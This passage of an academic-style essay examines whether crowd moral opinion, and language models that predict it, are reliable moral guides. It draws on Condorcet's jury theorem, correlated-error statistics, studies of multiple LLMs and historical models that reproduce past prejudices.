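A predicted opinion has no person behind it to blame, which matters partly because accountability helps us judge whether to trust advice. People who will have to answer for their advice have a reason to be careful, and when they aren't, we learn to trust them less. Comparing a model's predictions with polls can also help us judge whether to trust it. But even if the model tests well, the asker has nobody to hold responsible if the advice ends a relationship.

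Wanting somebody to blame can also be a bad reason for seeking advice. Sliwa describes a woman who consults her mother about every hard decision and blames her mother whenever one goes wrong. In Sliwa's view, she is avoiding responsibility rather than really asking for advice. Consulting a model instead would not change this, because she could blame "what everyone thinks". Howell argues that people who defer still act freely, which suggests that they remain responsible for what they do, whoever or whatever they consulted.

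### Predicted votes and cast votes

Suppose four people share a house, and one of them correctly predicts that the others would vote to ban overnight guests. If he announces the ban without holding a vote, they can still object that he never asked them. Besides revealing opinions, a vote gives the losers a reason to go along with a decision they still think is mistaken.

This point doesn't affect the asker's private question, because no vote could make it wrong to read a partner's messages. It matters when a group needs a common rule, such as how driverless cars should behave in an unavoidable crash. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built for that purpose from the Moral Machine data. The system would apply only when a car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

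The data came from 1,303,778 people, who had made 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes, or about 14 each. The researchers described each outcome by a list of numbers, x, which covers who would die, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. For each person, they estimated a list of weights, β, for how much each feature mattered. The probability that this person prefers outcome x to outcome z is then

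P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here β · (x − z) is the difference between the two outcomes' weighted scores, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns it into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%.

A car can't run 1.3 million models in a split second, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights into a single model, and the system picks the outcome that scores highest on it. The researchers proved that, for the preferences this model represents, the same outcome would win under a wide range of common voting rules.

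However, averaging weights can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose three people choose between A and B, and A's score minus B's is 1 for two of them and -3 for the third. The first two each pick A with probability 0.84, and the third almost certainly picks B, so A would win a majority vote about 71% of the time. But the third person's stronger preference brings the average difference to about -0.33, so the system picks B.

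This seems to have rarely mattered in practice. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the system's choice matched the winner of a simulated election among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options, and 95.1% with ten. But these figures compare one model with other models, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the real 1.3 million people would have chosen collectively. They also ran a simulation with 20 invented voters whose preferences they knew. With 30 choices per voter, the system picked the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time. With 40 voters, this rose to 89.3%, so a very large electorate may make up for having only 14 choices from each person.

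Even if the predictions matched the visitors' answers perfectly, those answers would not be votes. The website was created to study how people make such decisions, and the researchers only later realised that they could use the data to automate them. People who never visited the website had no say. Voters in a referendum could have campaigned, changed their minds after hearing objections, or refused to accept that a victim's gender or profession should count at all.

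Some of the same researchers worked on a system closer to a vote, which helps a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. If people who will live with the decisions knowingly agree to let models stand in for them, that agreement gives the models' choices some authority, much as a delegate's choices have. Accurate prediction alone would not give them that authority.

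### When nobody can ask the person

The housemates' complaint no longer holds when asking is impossible. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted tube feeding to continue. The usual standard in such cases is substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen.

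When it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives identify the patient's preference only slightly more often than chance, according to Earp and colleagues. A patient preference predictor would estimate that preference from a survey of people of similar age, sex and background. Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version, a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records.

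Critics of the survey-based version object that it uses the wrong kind of evidence. Even if most young women would refuse the feeding tube, that fact was not one of this woman's own reasons. Patients may also care about how others reach the decision, and some might prefer a husband's mistaken guess to an algorithm's correct one.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalised version doesn't solve the problem. If the woman wrote about what she would want, her family can read it, see when she wrote it and tell whether she was joking. If she didn't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people while imitating her voice. Marchegiani would rather have software find the patient's own statements and leave their interpretation to the family and doctors. This argument is strongest when the patient left either a clear statement or nothing relevant.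 Many patients probably leave scattered hints, and a model might combine those better than a grieving family could.

Relatives seem to want help without giving up the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for others. Twenty-one supported the use of predictors, but a major theme was that relatives should determine how treatment decisions are made. Leaving this to relatives also keeps someone accountable for the decision.

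The case for predicting the patient's choice is unusually strong because that choice would have settled the matter. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on that decision. For an adult's own treatment, the moral claim is widely accepted. No similar claim applies to snooping, because public opinion doesn't decide whether it is wrong. Where the public does have a right to decide, as with rules for driverless cars, people can usually vote in advance.

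### Which objections are special to predictions

Comparing a mere predictor with a real poll, as well as with a friend, helps to separate the objections:

| | Friend's bare verdict | Real poll | Mere predictor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the asker see the reasons? | No | No | No |
| Does the source judge the act? | Usually | Yes, each respondent does | No |
| Who vouches for the claim that it is wrong? | The friend | Each respondent, for their own view | Perhaps nobody |
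| Can it settle a group's decision? | Only if the group agreed to that | Only if the group agreed to that | Only if the group agreed to that |

Hills's and Howell's objections apply to all three columns, so they give the asker no reason to prefer a friend who won't explain their advice over a model. The objection that nobody is responsible for the overall verdict applies to polls almost as much as to predictions, since no respondent is responsible for the majority view.

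Unlike advice, a prediction may report the opinion of people who have never considered the question. They can't withdraw an answer they didn't give or correct the model when it gets them wrong. This matters little to the asker, who only wants evidence about the phone, if the prediction is accurate. But it is a serious objection to using even a perfect prediction to impose a rule on people in their own name.

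## When a crowd's moral opinion is more reliable than one person's

An asker who only wants evidence about the partner's phone still needs to know how good the evidence is. An accurate prediction tells them what a crowd thinks, but the earlier calculations assumed that the crowd is right about three out of four acts. Whether a real crowd does that well, and whether it does better than one of its members, depends on how its members err.

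### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved the basic result in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person independently picks the correct one with the same probability p, and the group adopts the majority's answer. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being correct rises toward 1 if p is above one half and falls toward 0 if p is below one half.

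If each person independently has a 0.6 probability of being right, a majority of three people is right about 65% of the time. This is the probability that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). A majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time. If each of the 101 is right with probability 0.4 instead, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

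To see why, suppose two people join a group with an odd number of members. They can change the majority only if the group was split by a single vote and both of them vote against the leading side. In such a split, one member of the leading side can be treated as having broken a tie among the others. The newcomers then turn a wrong majority into a right one with probability (1 − p)p², and a right one into a wrong one with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever p is above one half.

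The majority view of a very large group can be reliable even when each member is only slightly better than chance. If each person is right 51% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 58% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 is right about 98% of the time. A model that has learned from millions of writers might therefore seem to be an excellent moral adviser, even if each writer is right only slightly more than half the time.

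That conclusion depends on all of Condorcet's assumptions, and each is doubtful for moral opinion. The philosopher Alvin Goldman used the theorem in 2010 to defend the reliability of intuitions, the immediate judgments about cases that philosophers use as evidence. Palmira replied in *How to Condorcet a Goldman* that all the theorem's original conditions are unrealistic for intuitions.

### Errors with a common cause

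People misunderstand the independence assumption more often than any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes can be dependent even when voters don't influence one another. Two people who have never met may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts, so when one is mistaken, the other is more likely to be mistaken too. For example, if both grew up on films in which a jealous lover reads a partner's letters and turns out to be right, both may be too lenient about snooping.

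A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose that three quarters of acts are straightforward, and each person judges them correctly with probability 0.7. In the other quarter something misleads nearly everyone, such as a harm that is hard to see, and each person is right with probability only 0.3. Overall, each person is right 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the time, as before. The majority's record is very different:

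| Group size | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Right 60% of the time on average, but misled together on a quarter of acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

In the last column, the majority is never right more than 75% of the time, however many people join. This is an example of a newer jury theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as more realistic than Condorcet's. If people are more often competent than misled, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the right answer, plus half of any cases in which they favour neither answer.

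In this example, pooling the opinions of eleven people achieves about three quarters of the possible gain. Earlier estimates suggest that a model's predictions of public opinion are as informative as the answers of between six and 58 survey respondents. If those estimates also hold for moral verdicts, a model already provides most of the benefit of pooling, and predicting the same crowd more accurately would add little.

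Pooling opinions also makes a wrong answer more likely when an act misleads most people. On the misleading quarter of acts, a randomly chosen friend is right 30% of the time, but a majority of 101 people is almost never right. The asker can't easily tell whether an act is misleading, because the majority is the same size when it is misled as when it is right. For example, 70% of people might condemn snooping in either case.

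The assumption of competence, that each person is more likely to be right than wrong, is also stronger than it sounds. People who share a prejudice against a group can be wrong far more than half the time about how it should be treated.

Moral disagreement between countries is evidence that large crowds often fail to meet Condorcet's conditions. Any two large crowds that met them would almost always both be right, and so would almost always agree. Yet majorities in different countries disagree about whether divorce and drinking alcohol are morally acceptable. If each of these questions has one correct answer that holds everywhere, the majority in at least one country is wrong. Local circumstances could justify some of the differences, though, and a relativist would deny that one answer holds everywhere.

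### What averaging removes from a rating

For ratings, the same distinction between private and common mistakes takes a simple form. Suppose there is a correct rating for an act, and everyone's rating misses it by a shared error b plus some noise. The noise differs from person to person, averages out to zero, and has standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average of n people's ratings is then

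b² + σ²/n

Suppose everyone's ratings share an error of 1 point, and each rating also has independent noise of 2 points. One person's rating then has an expected squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging ten people's ratings reduces this to 1.4, and averaging 100 reduces it to 1.04. Adding more people can't bring it below 1, because averaging doesn't remove the shared error.

Pollsters' margins of error cover only random sampling error, not a bias that people share. If the correct rating for reading a partner's messages is -3 and people are, on average, a point too lenient, a bigger survey will estimate the public's average more precisely, but that average will still be -2. The asker may mistake this precision for accuracy.

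The best-known success of a crowd comes from a competition at a cattle fair in 1906, in which visitors guessed the weight of an ox. Francis Galton studied the guesses and found that the middle one was within 0.8% of the true weight. This accuracy evidently depended on the visitors having no strong common tendency to guess high or low, which Galton could establish because someone had weighed the ox.

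The social scientist Scott Page gives a more general formula, which allows for errors that are correlated without always going the same way:

expected squared error = B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n) × Cov

Here B is the average bias, Var is the variance of people's errors, and Cov is the average covariance between two people's errors. A vivid news story might make everyone too harsh about one act, and another story might make everyone too lenient about a different one. Over many acts these errors cancel, so they add to Cov but not to B. With B = 1, Var = 4 and a correlation of 0.25 between any two people's errors, Cov is 1. The expected squared error for 100 people is then 2.03, instead of 1.04 with uncorrelated errors, and it never falls below 2 however many people are added. Someone asking about a single act still gets the shared error from a news story, because opposite errors about other acts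 don't correct the verdict on that one.

A model that predicts the average adds its own error, which can help or harm. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's ratings were about 0.9 points away from people's, nearly always in the more extreme direction. If 100 people rate a wrong act one point too leniently, a model that overshoots their average by exactly 0.9 points will, purely by luck, almost cancel their mistake, reducing the expected squared error from 1.04 to 0.05. If they rate it one point too harshly, the same overshoot raises the error to 3.65.

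### The diversity prediction theorem

People sometimes defend the wisdom of crowds with a result that Page calls the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between people's ratings and the crowd's mean. Suppose the correct rating is -3 and three people give -4, -2 and 0. Their mean is -2, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 0 and 4, which average 2.67. The difference, 3.67 − 2.67, is 1, which equals the crowd's squared error, as the theorem requires.

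The equation holds for any set of numbers, so it doesn't require people to be competent or independent. A crowd's average therefore never has a larger squared error than its members have on average. But this is a weak standard, because a crowd can meet it without being more accurate than most of its members. In the example, the first two people each have a squared error of 1, the same as the crowd's, so only the third would gain by adopting the crowd's view.

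More disagreement can increase the crowd's error, even though diversity has a minus sign in the theorem. If the third person's rating changes from 0 to +3, diversity rises from 2.67 to 8.67, but the average individual error rises from 3.67 to 12.67, so the crowd's error rises from 1 to 4. Romaniega (2023) criticises arguments for diversity that overlook this, and points out that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the theorem. A small average individual error guarantees a small crowd error, but high diversity does not.

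The LessWrong essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* points out that the theorem rearranges a standard formula in statistics, and questions whether it gives anyone a reason to adopt the average view. One reason for doubt is that the theorem uses squared errors, which give large mistakes extra weight. If the ratings are still -4, -2 and 0 but the correct one is -4, the three people are 0, 2 and 4 points away from it, or 2 on average, and their mean rating is also 2 points away. The mean is therefore no closer to the correct rating than the people are on average, although the squared error still falls from 6.67 to 4.

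A crowd's average rating is closer to the truth than its members' ratings typically are only if some members are too harsh and others too lenient. If they all err in the same direction, averaging doesn't help. An asker would have to know that the public's errors go in both directions before preferring its average to their own rating, and the theorem doesn't show that they do.

### How a model can take a vote without being told to

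A mere predictor that has learned a range of opinions still has to output one verdict. Depending on how it chooses that verdict, the asker gets either one random person's view or the majority's.

Suppose 60% of the writers in a model's training data call an act wrong, and the model has learned to give "wrong" a probability of exactly 0.6. If it draws its answer at random with that probability, consulting it is like consulting one randomly chosen writer. Developers can change this with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the model answers "wrong" 69% of the time, and at T = 0.1 about 98% of the time. As T approaches zero, that share approaches 100%, so the model's answer is in effect the result of a majority vote among the writers.

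Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Transcendence* when a model can outperform the people it learned from. They first proved that plain imitation never beats the best source if every source answers every kind of question equally often. A model that copies sources who are right 50% and 70% of the time, in equal proportion, is right 60% of the time, because an average can't exceed its largest member. Low-temperature sampling, which favors the model's likeliest answer, beats the best source whenever that answer is right more often than the source is.

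Researchers trained small language models on the written records of chess games from a public website, limiting each model to games by players up to a certain rating. The models were not given the board or the rules. At a temperature near zero, where a model almost always picks the most likely move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions in each game. Weak players usually make reasonable moves, and they blunder in different ways, so the most likely move is seldom a blunder.

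The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves, and suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Most of the mistakes that stronger players still make are ones none of them can see, so a vote can't correct them. Zhang and colleagues say their results show that errors were removed and are not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

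Models give the majority's answer nearly every time, so they are poor guides to how much people disagree. From Condorcet's point of view this is an advantage, because the asker gets the majority's verdict instead of one randomly chosen person's opinion. Whether this helps depends on whether the asker wants to know how opinion divides or which side is more likely to be right.

### Three ways to outperform one's sources

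Voting is only one way for a model to do better than the people it learned from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways: removing noise, selecting the right expert, and combining knowledge that no single person has. They tested each with invented facts about fictional people and places, so no model could already know the answers.

One experiment tested noise removal using simulated sources that each knew a random part of the facts and were wrong about the rest. With 100 sources that were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but at a temperature of 1 it did about as well as a single source.

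The most common answer was usually right even though each source was wrong far more often than right, which seems to violate Condorcet's theorem. This happened because each question had many possible wrong answers and the sources' mistakes were scattered among them at random. On a typical question, about 20 sources gave the right answer, and the other 80 were spread so thinly that no wrong answer got nearly as many votes. With many options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any other answer.

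The question whether an act is wrong has two answers, so everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer. If 20% of a crowd know the right answer, the majority's accuracy depends on how the other 80% choose. If they guess at random, half of them will be right by luck, so each person is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the majority in a crowd of 101 is right 98% of the time. If they all share a misconception, each person is right with probability 0.2 and the majority is practically always wrong. If some guess and the rest share a misconception, the guesses roughly cancel out, and the majority of a large crowd sides with the larger of the other two groups, those who know the answer or those who have been misled.

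People who have never thought hard about a moral question tend to pick up the view of those around them, as most people once did about slavery. They seldom guess at random, so wrong answers are probably scattered less often in morality than in trivia. They may be scattered more often on a question such as "What should I do about my partner?", which has many possible answers, but friends' bad advice also tends to follow familiar patterns.

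Selecting the right expert doesn't require people's errors to be independent, so it is more promising where misconceptions are common. In the second experiment, each source knew about certain topics and wrote more often about those. Even when each source knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, given enough sources who mostly kept to what they knew. Something similar could happen with moral questions. People who have nursed a dying parent probably write more about end-of-life care than others do, and they may judge it better. But outrage and self-interest also make people write, so the people who write most about snooping may not be the ones who understand it best.

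The hardest test required the model to connect two facts found in different sources. It answered 34% of these questions correctly, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple shortcut based on which facts appear together scored 20%. A moral equivalent would be combining a little-known finding that snooping makes suspicion worse with the widely held principle that people shouldn't do needless damage to a relationship. A model that only predicted people's opinions could remove noise, but it couldn't disagree with public opinion for reasons like these.

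Morality also has nothing like the result of a game. Zhang and colleagues could show that their models had improved because they won more often against opponents of measured strength. They could also choose training data by rating, which is based on who beats whom, but no such ratings exist for moral judges.

### What the crowd would be right about

All these results assume that some answers are correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems require only that the correct answer doesn't depend on the vote or on how many people take part. They don't require moral realism, and several theories of what makes an act wrong can meet the condition. The crowd's opinion is worth much more under some of these theories than others.

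For a realist, whether snooping is wrong doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, just as the ox's weight didn't depend on anyone's guess. The crowd's opinion is then evidence about whether snooping is wrong, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether people are competent and how far they share errors. A realist can accept that 70% of people condemn snooping and still ask whether they are in a position to know. Wrongness can't be measured directly, as the ox's weight could, so the realist has to look for indirect signs of reliability, such as whether people keep their view when they learn more and whether those with no stake in the matter agree.

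A relativist holds that an act is wrong relative to the norms of a particular society. On this view the crowd is in a much better position to judge, because people usually know the norms they live by well, much as native speakers know their own grammar. The most serious error is consulting the wrong crowd. A model that blends the opinions of many countries could be wrong about all of them, and the average American opinion would be of little use to someone in Jakarta.

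Even under some forms of moral relativism, a majority can be mistaken about what is wrong. A society may be committed to privacy in its laws and its treatment of letters, while most of its members haven't noticed that the same norm covers phones. If wrongness depends on the society's deeper commitments rather than its current opinions, the majority could be wrong about snooping on phones by their own society's standards.

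Some philosophers think wrongness depends on human responses, roughly as being funny depends on what makes people laugh. In the simplest version, an act is wrong if most people disapprove of it. A complete and honest poll then can't be mistaken, because the disapproval it records is what makes the act wrong, and we don't need Condorcet's theorem to show that the majority is reliable. Errors can come only from measurement, for example from a small sample or a model that mispredicts the majority.

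Few philosophers accept the simple version, on which people's actual responses determine what is right, since it implies that a cruel practice becomes acceptable once most people stop objecting to it. A more popular version appeals to the responses people would have if they were fully informed and thought clearly. Adler, in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, examines accounts of this kind, on which moral facts consist in the idealised preferences of a community of advisers. Actual opinion is then evidence of idealised opinion. Pooling opinions reduces the effect of errors that differ from person to person, such as those caused by tiredness or a bad mood. It doesn't make up for facts that idealised advisers would know but almost everybody lacks.

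Adler asks what the moral facts would be if even the idealised advisers disagreed. Someone would need a rule for combining their rankings of the options. If reasonable rules gave different results, even knowing each adviser's ranking exactly would not settle the answer. A model's single verdict would hide the choice of rule, as averaging the weights did in the system for driverless cars.

The correct answer might also differ from person to person, if what someone ought to do depends on that person's values. Each survey respondent then reports what is right given their own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes jury theorems for such cases. Under suitable assumptions, a large majority vote reliably finds the option that is correct for most people. That helps in choosing a common rule, but an asker with unusual values can learn very little from it.

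These theorems don't help someone who thinks that moral verdicts only express attitudes and are never correct or incorrect. For everyone else, confidence in the crowd should depend partly on which of these views is most plausible. The views that make the crowd most reliable also narrow what it is reliable about. If "wrong" just means "most people here disapprove", the crowd can reliably say whether an act is wrong in that sense, but a person worried about hurting their partner may have been asking something else.

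### Whether several models make a new crowd

Someone who distrusts one chatbot can consult five. If each were independent and right 60% of the time, a majority of the five would be right about 68% of the time. But developers train models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the chatbots' verdicts are probably not independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one set of 71 models that answered over 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Someone who consults the five most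 accurate models may therefore be choosing the five whose errors overlap most.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. This task is closer to moral rating because people can reasonably disagree about the answers. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If that held for moral ratings, averaging ten equally good models would remove only about 32% of the variance of a single model's errors, whereas averaging ten independent models would remove 90%. At that correlation, no number of models could remove more than 35%. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because any mistake in a human rating makes both models appear to err in the same direction.

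The first of these measures is useless for yes-or-no verdicts, because two models that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. A useful measure has to reflect how often the models are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses one that does. Of the comparisons in which at least one of two models is wrong, it measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each misjudge 20% of acts. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 4% of acts and at least one is wrong about 36%, so the measure is 11%. If they always fail together, it is 100%, and the second model adds nothing.

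A panel of AI models did worse than its best member in a test on a subject with an answer key. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so models with the right answer were often outvoted. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

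Comparing a panel of models with the best single model is a demanding test, because identifying the best model requires an answer key. Someone with a moral question has no key, so it is fairer to compare the panel with a model picked more or less at random, which the panel could still beat. The person also can't tell when a lone dissenting model is right, though they can at least read its reasons.

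A panel of AI models that only predict human opinion may do so slightly better than one model does, as Russo and colleagues found. But the most it can do is reproduce the human crowd's opinion, including its shared errors.

Letting models discuss a moral dilemma before they answer can change their judgments. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models. Each model rated dilemmas alone, on a scale from 1 to 7, and then copies of the same model discussed them in pairs or groups of three. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to save several, such as pushing someone to their death, all six models rated the harm more acceptable after discussion, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Pooled across models, discussion raised the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 80%. When the harm was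 indirect, there was no significant change.

The copies had the same training and the same information, so none of them brought new evidence to the discussion. Averaging several copies' separate answers would have removed some random variation without changing the typical verdict, but the discussion did change it. Someone who saw three copies agree after a long exchange might take this as confirmation of the answer, when the exchange had produced it.

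Human groups also become more willing to accept harm for the greater good when they discuss such dilemmas. Earlier research that Keshmirian and colleagues cite attributes this to people paying more attention to consequences. Among the models, the cause seemed to vary. Some groups became more willing to break moral rules in general, while groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing mainly when breaking the rule had the best consequences. The similar shift in verdicts therefore doesn't make a discussion among models a good substitute for one among people.

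Whether the shift is an improvement depends on which moral theory is right. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on everyone's welfare, might welcome it, but someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a means would not. Deliberation can make a group's members more competent by spreading information and arguments, but it can also spread one member's mistake to the rest. An asker who wants to use several models as a check should therefore question each one separately and compare their reasons before showing any of them another's answer.

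## Moral errors that most people share

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but an error that most people make in the same direction stays in the average. Nobody can list the moral errors that today's majorities share, but some old opinion polls show overwhelming support for moral views that nearly everyone now rejects.

### What an accurate prediction would have been in 1958

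Gallup, the polling company, first asked about marriage between Black and white people in 1958, when 4% of US adults approved. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), approval reached 20% in 1968, 64% in 1997 and 94% in 2021.

Suppose someone in 1958 had asked a perfect predictor of American opinion whether interracial marriage was wrong. Personal approval isn't quite the same as a moral verdict, but so few Americans approved that its answer would almost certainly have been yes. In 2021 its answer would have been no, although the couples were doing the same thing in both years. If the question has one correct answer, the predictor was wrong at least once, even though it matched public opinion both times.

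The asker could not have told from the 1958 poll that the majority was wrong. Anyone who thinks of the public as a Condorcet jury would take a majority that large as excellent evidence that it was right. The Supreme Court legalised interracial marriage nationwide in 1967, but Gallup reports that in 1978, 54% of Americans still disapproved of it and 36% approved.

A prediction for the whole country would also have hidden who disagreed. In 1968, 17% of white adults approved, compared with 56% of non-white adults. By today's standards, the people the prejudice demeaned judged the question better, but they were too few to change the total much.

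### Models trained on old text

Several research groups have built models that approximate predictors from the past. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected text from the 13th to the 21st century and trained two models for each century, 18 in all. They started from versions of Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and they acknowledge that the results reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. This is hard to avoid because, as Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs*, a model can't forget what it has learned, and no prompt fully removes its knowledge of later events.

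Later projects therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone. Göttlich and Voth's team in Zurich built one called Ranke-4B, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another, which has 7.24 billion parameters and no training data from after 1913. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1930.

In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had Talkie and GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences about contested practices such as contraception, the death penalty and paid work for married women. They adapted the sentences from old survey questions, removing moral vocabulary and leaving the verdict blank. Talkie's completions described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage" and hitting a misbehaving child as justifiable. The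 two models gave opposite verdicts on 10 of the 12 sentences, but their verdicts would probably differ less often on ordinary acts, because the researchers deliberately chose contested practices.

As far as anyone can tell, Talkie does not reliably predict public opinion in its own time. On the eight questions that came from early Gallup polls, its verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll five times, which is little better than guessing. Those polls began in the mid-1930s and some date from the 1960s, so opinion may have changed by then. The people who wrote books and newspapers also differed from the public. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* explored the characters that Talkie produces and found that physicians, journalists and gentlemen were common, while the voices of women and others whom publishers excluded were missing. *Chronologic* (2026) adds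 that compressing documents into a model may flatten the differences between them.

Training a model on a period's text is enough to reproduce its prejudices, as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) shows with models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller of two models produced an antisemitic stereotype, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic report and made up contradictory numbers. The phrase invites such text, and a neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice instead. *Wieszcz-XIX* regards the antisemitic output as evidence that the model learned its sources accurately, which is what historians need from it. Someone who wanted moral advice would need a model that did not repeat its sources' prejudices.

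### Whether today's majorities make similar errors

Yakura's team also let 240 people talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5. One participant, who reported that morality seemed relative to its time, added, "It made me wonder what we believe now that future generations will find shocking." Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that we probably hold at least one such belief. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing that involves many members of society, with slavery as his model case.

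His first argument is inductive. Almost every past society committed such wrongs, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were acting well. The Romans congratulated themselves for abolishing human sacrifice while keeping slaves and crucifying people. Like us, they knew how much progress they had made but not how much remained.

The second argument is that small doubts accumulate. Suppose you consider 15 practices, such as imprisoning so many people or giving so little to the world's poor, and for each one you are 95% confident that it is not a catastrophe. If the 15 judgments are independent, you should be only about 46% confident (0.95¹⁵) that all of them are correct, which makes it more likely than not that at least one of the practices is a catastrophe.

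That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If either all of the possible mistakes were real or none were, the chance of having made no mistake would be 95%. If at most one could be real, it would be 25%. Williams thinks that many of them exclude each other, since a society can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently, and that a full list would have far more than 15 entries. But someone who is 99% confident about each of 15 independent practices gets 86%. The calculation is more useful for showing that small doubts accumulate than for estimating the chance of a mistake.

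The inductive argument depends only on past and present majorities disagreeing, not on present values being right. If the majorities of 1958 and 2021 gave opposite answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them was mistaken, so an overwhelming majority can be wrong even if we don't know which one was. This weakens the objection that the argument undermines itself by using present values to conclude that past societies were wrong and then casting doubt on those values.

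Williams considers other objections. A moral non-realist can deny that there were any moral facts for past societies to get wrong. Williams assumes there were, because he is writing for realists. Someone else might argue that people do no wrong if they could not have known better. Williams replies that a sincere Nazi might deserve less punishment but still lived a morally terrible life. This dispute matters little to someone deciding whether to trust a model, because they want to avoid acting wrongly rather than have an excuse for it.

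The last way to deny that most people share moral errors is to suppose that our generation is the first to get everything right. Williams allows that some generation might be the first, but says its parents would probably have got nearly everything right. He doubts that ours is that generation, because his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

None of this shows which practice is the catastrophe, but his examples suggest that it may be one that harms those with little or no say in the polls that record majority opinion, such as farm animals, prisoners and the very poor in other countries. Most adults, by contrast, can easily imagine both reading a partner's messages and having a partner read theirs. Shared error is therefore probably a smaller worry for someone who asks a model about reading a partner's messages than for someone who asks whether it is wrong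 to eat pork.

### How a model inherits the error

Developers who train a model to match the public's average moral rating also reward it for reproducing any error that the public shares. If that average is a point too lenient, a model that matches it gets a perfect score, while one that gives the correct rating is scored as a point off. A bigger model would not fix this, because it would just match the mistaken average more closely.

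This inheritance argument applies to more than rating scales. Qiu and colleagues make the same point about post-training on human preferences. People with a moral blind spot tend to prefer answers that reflect it.

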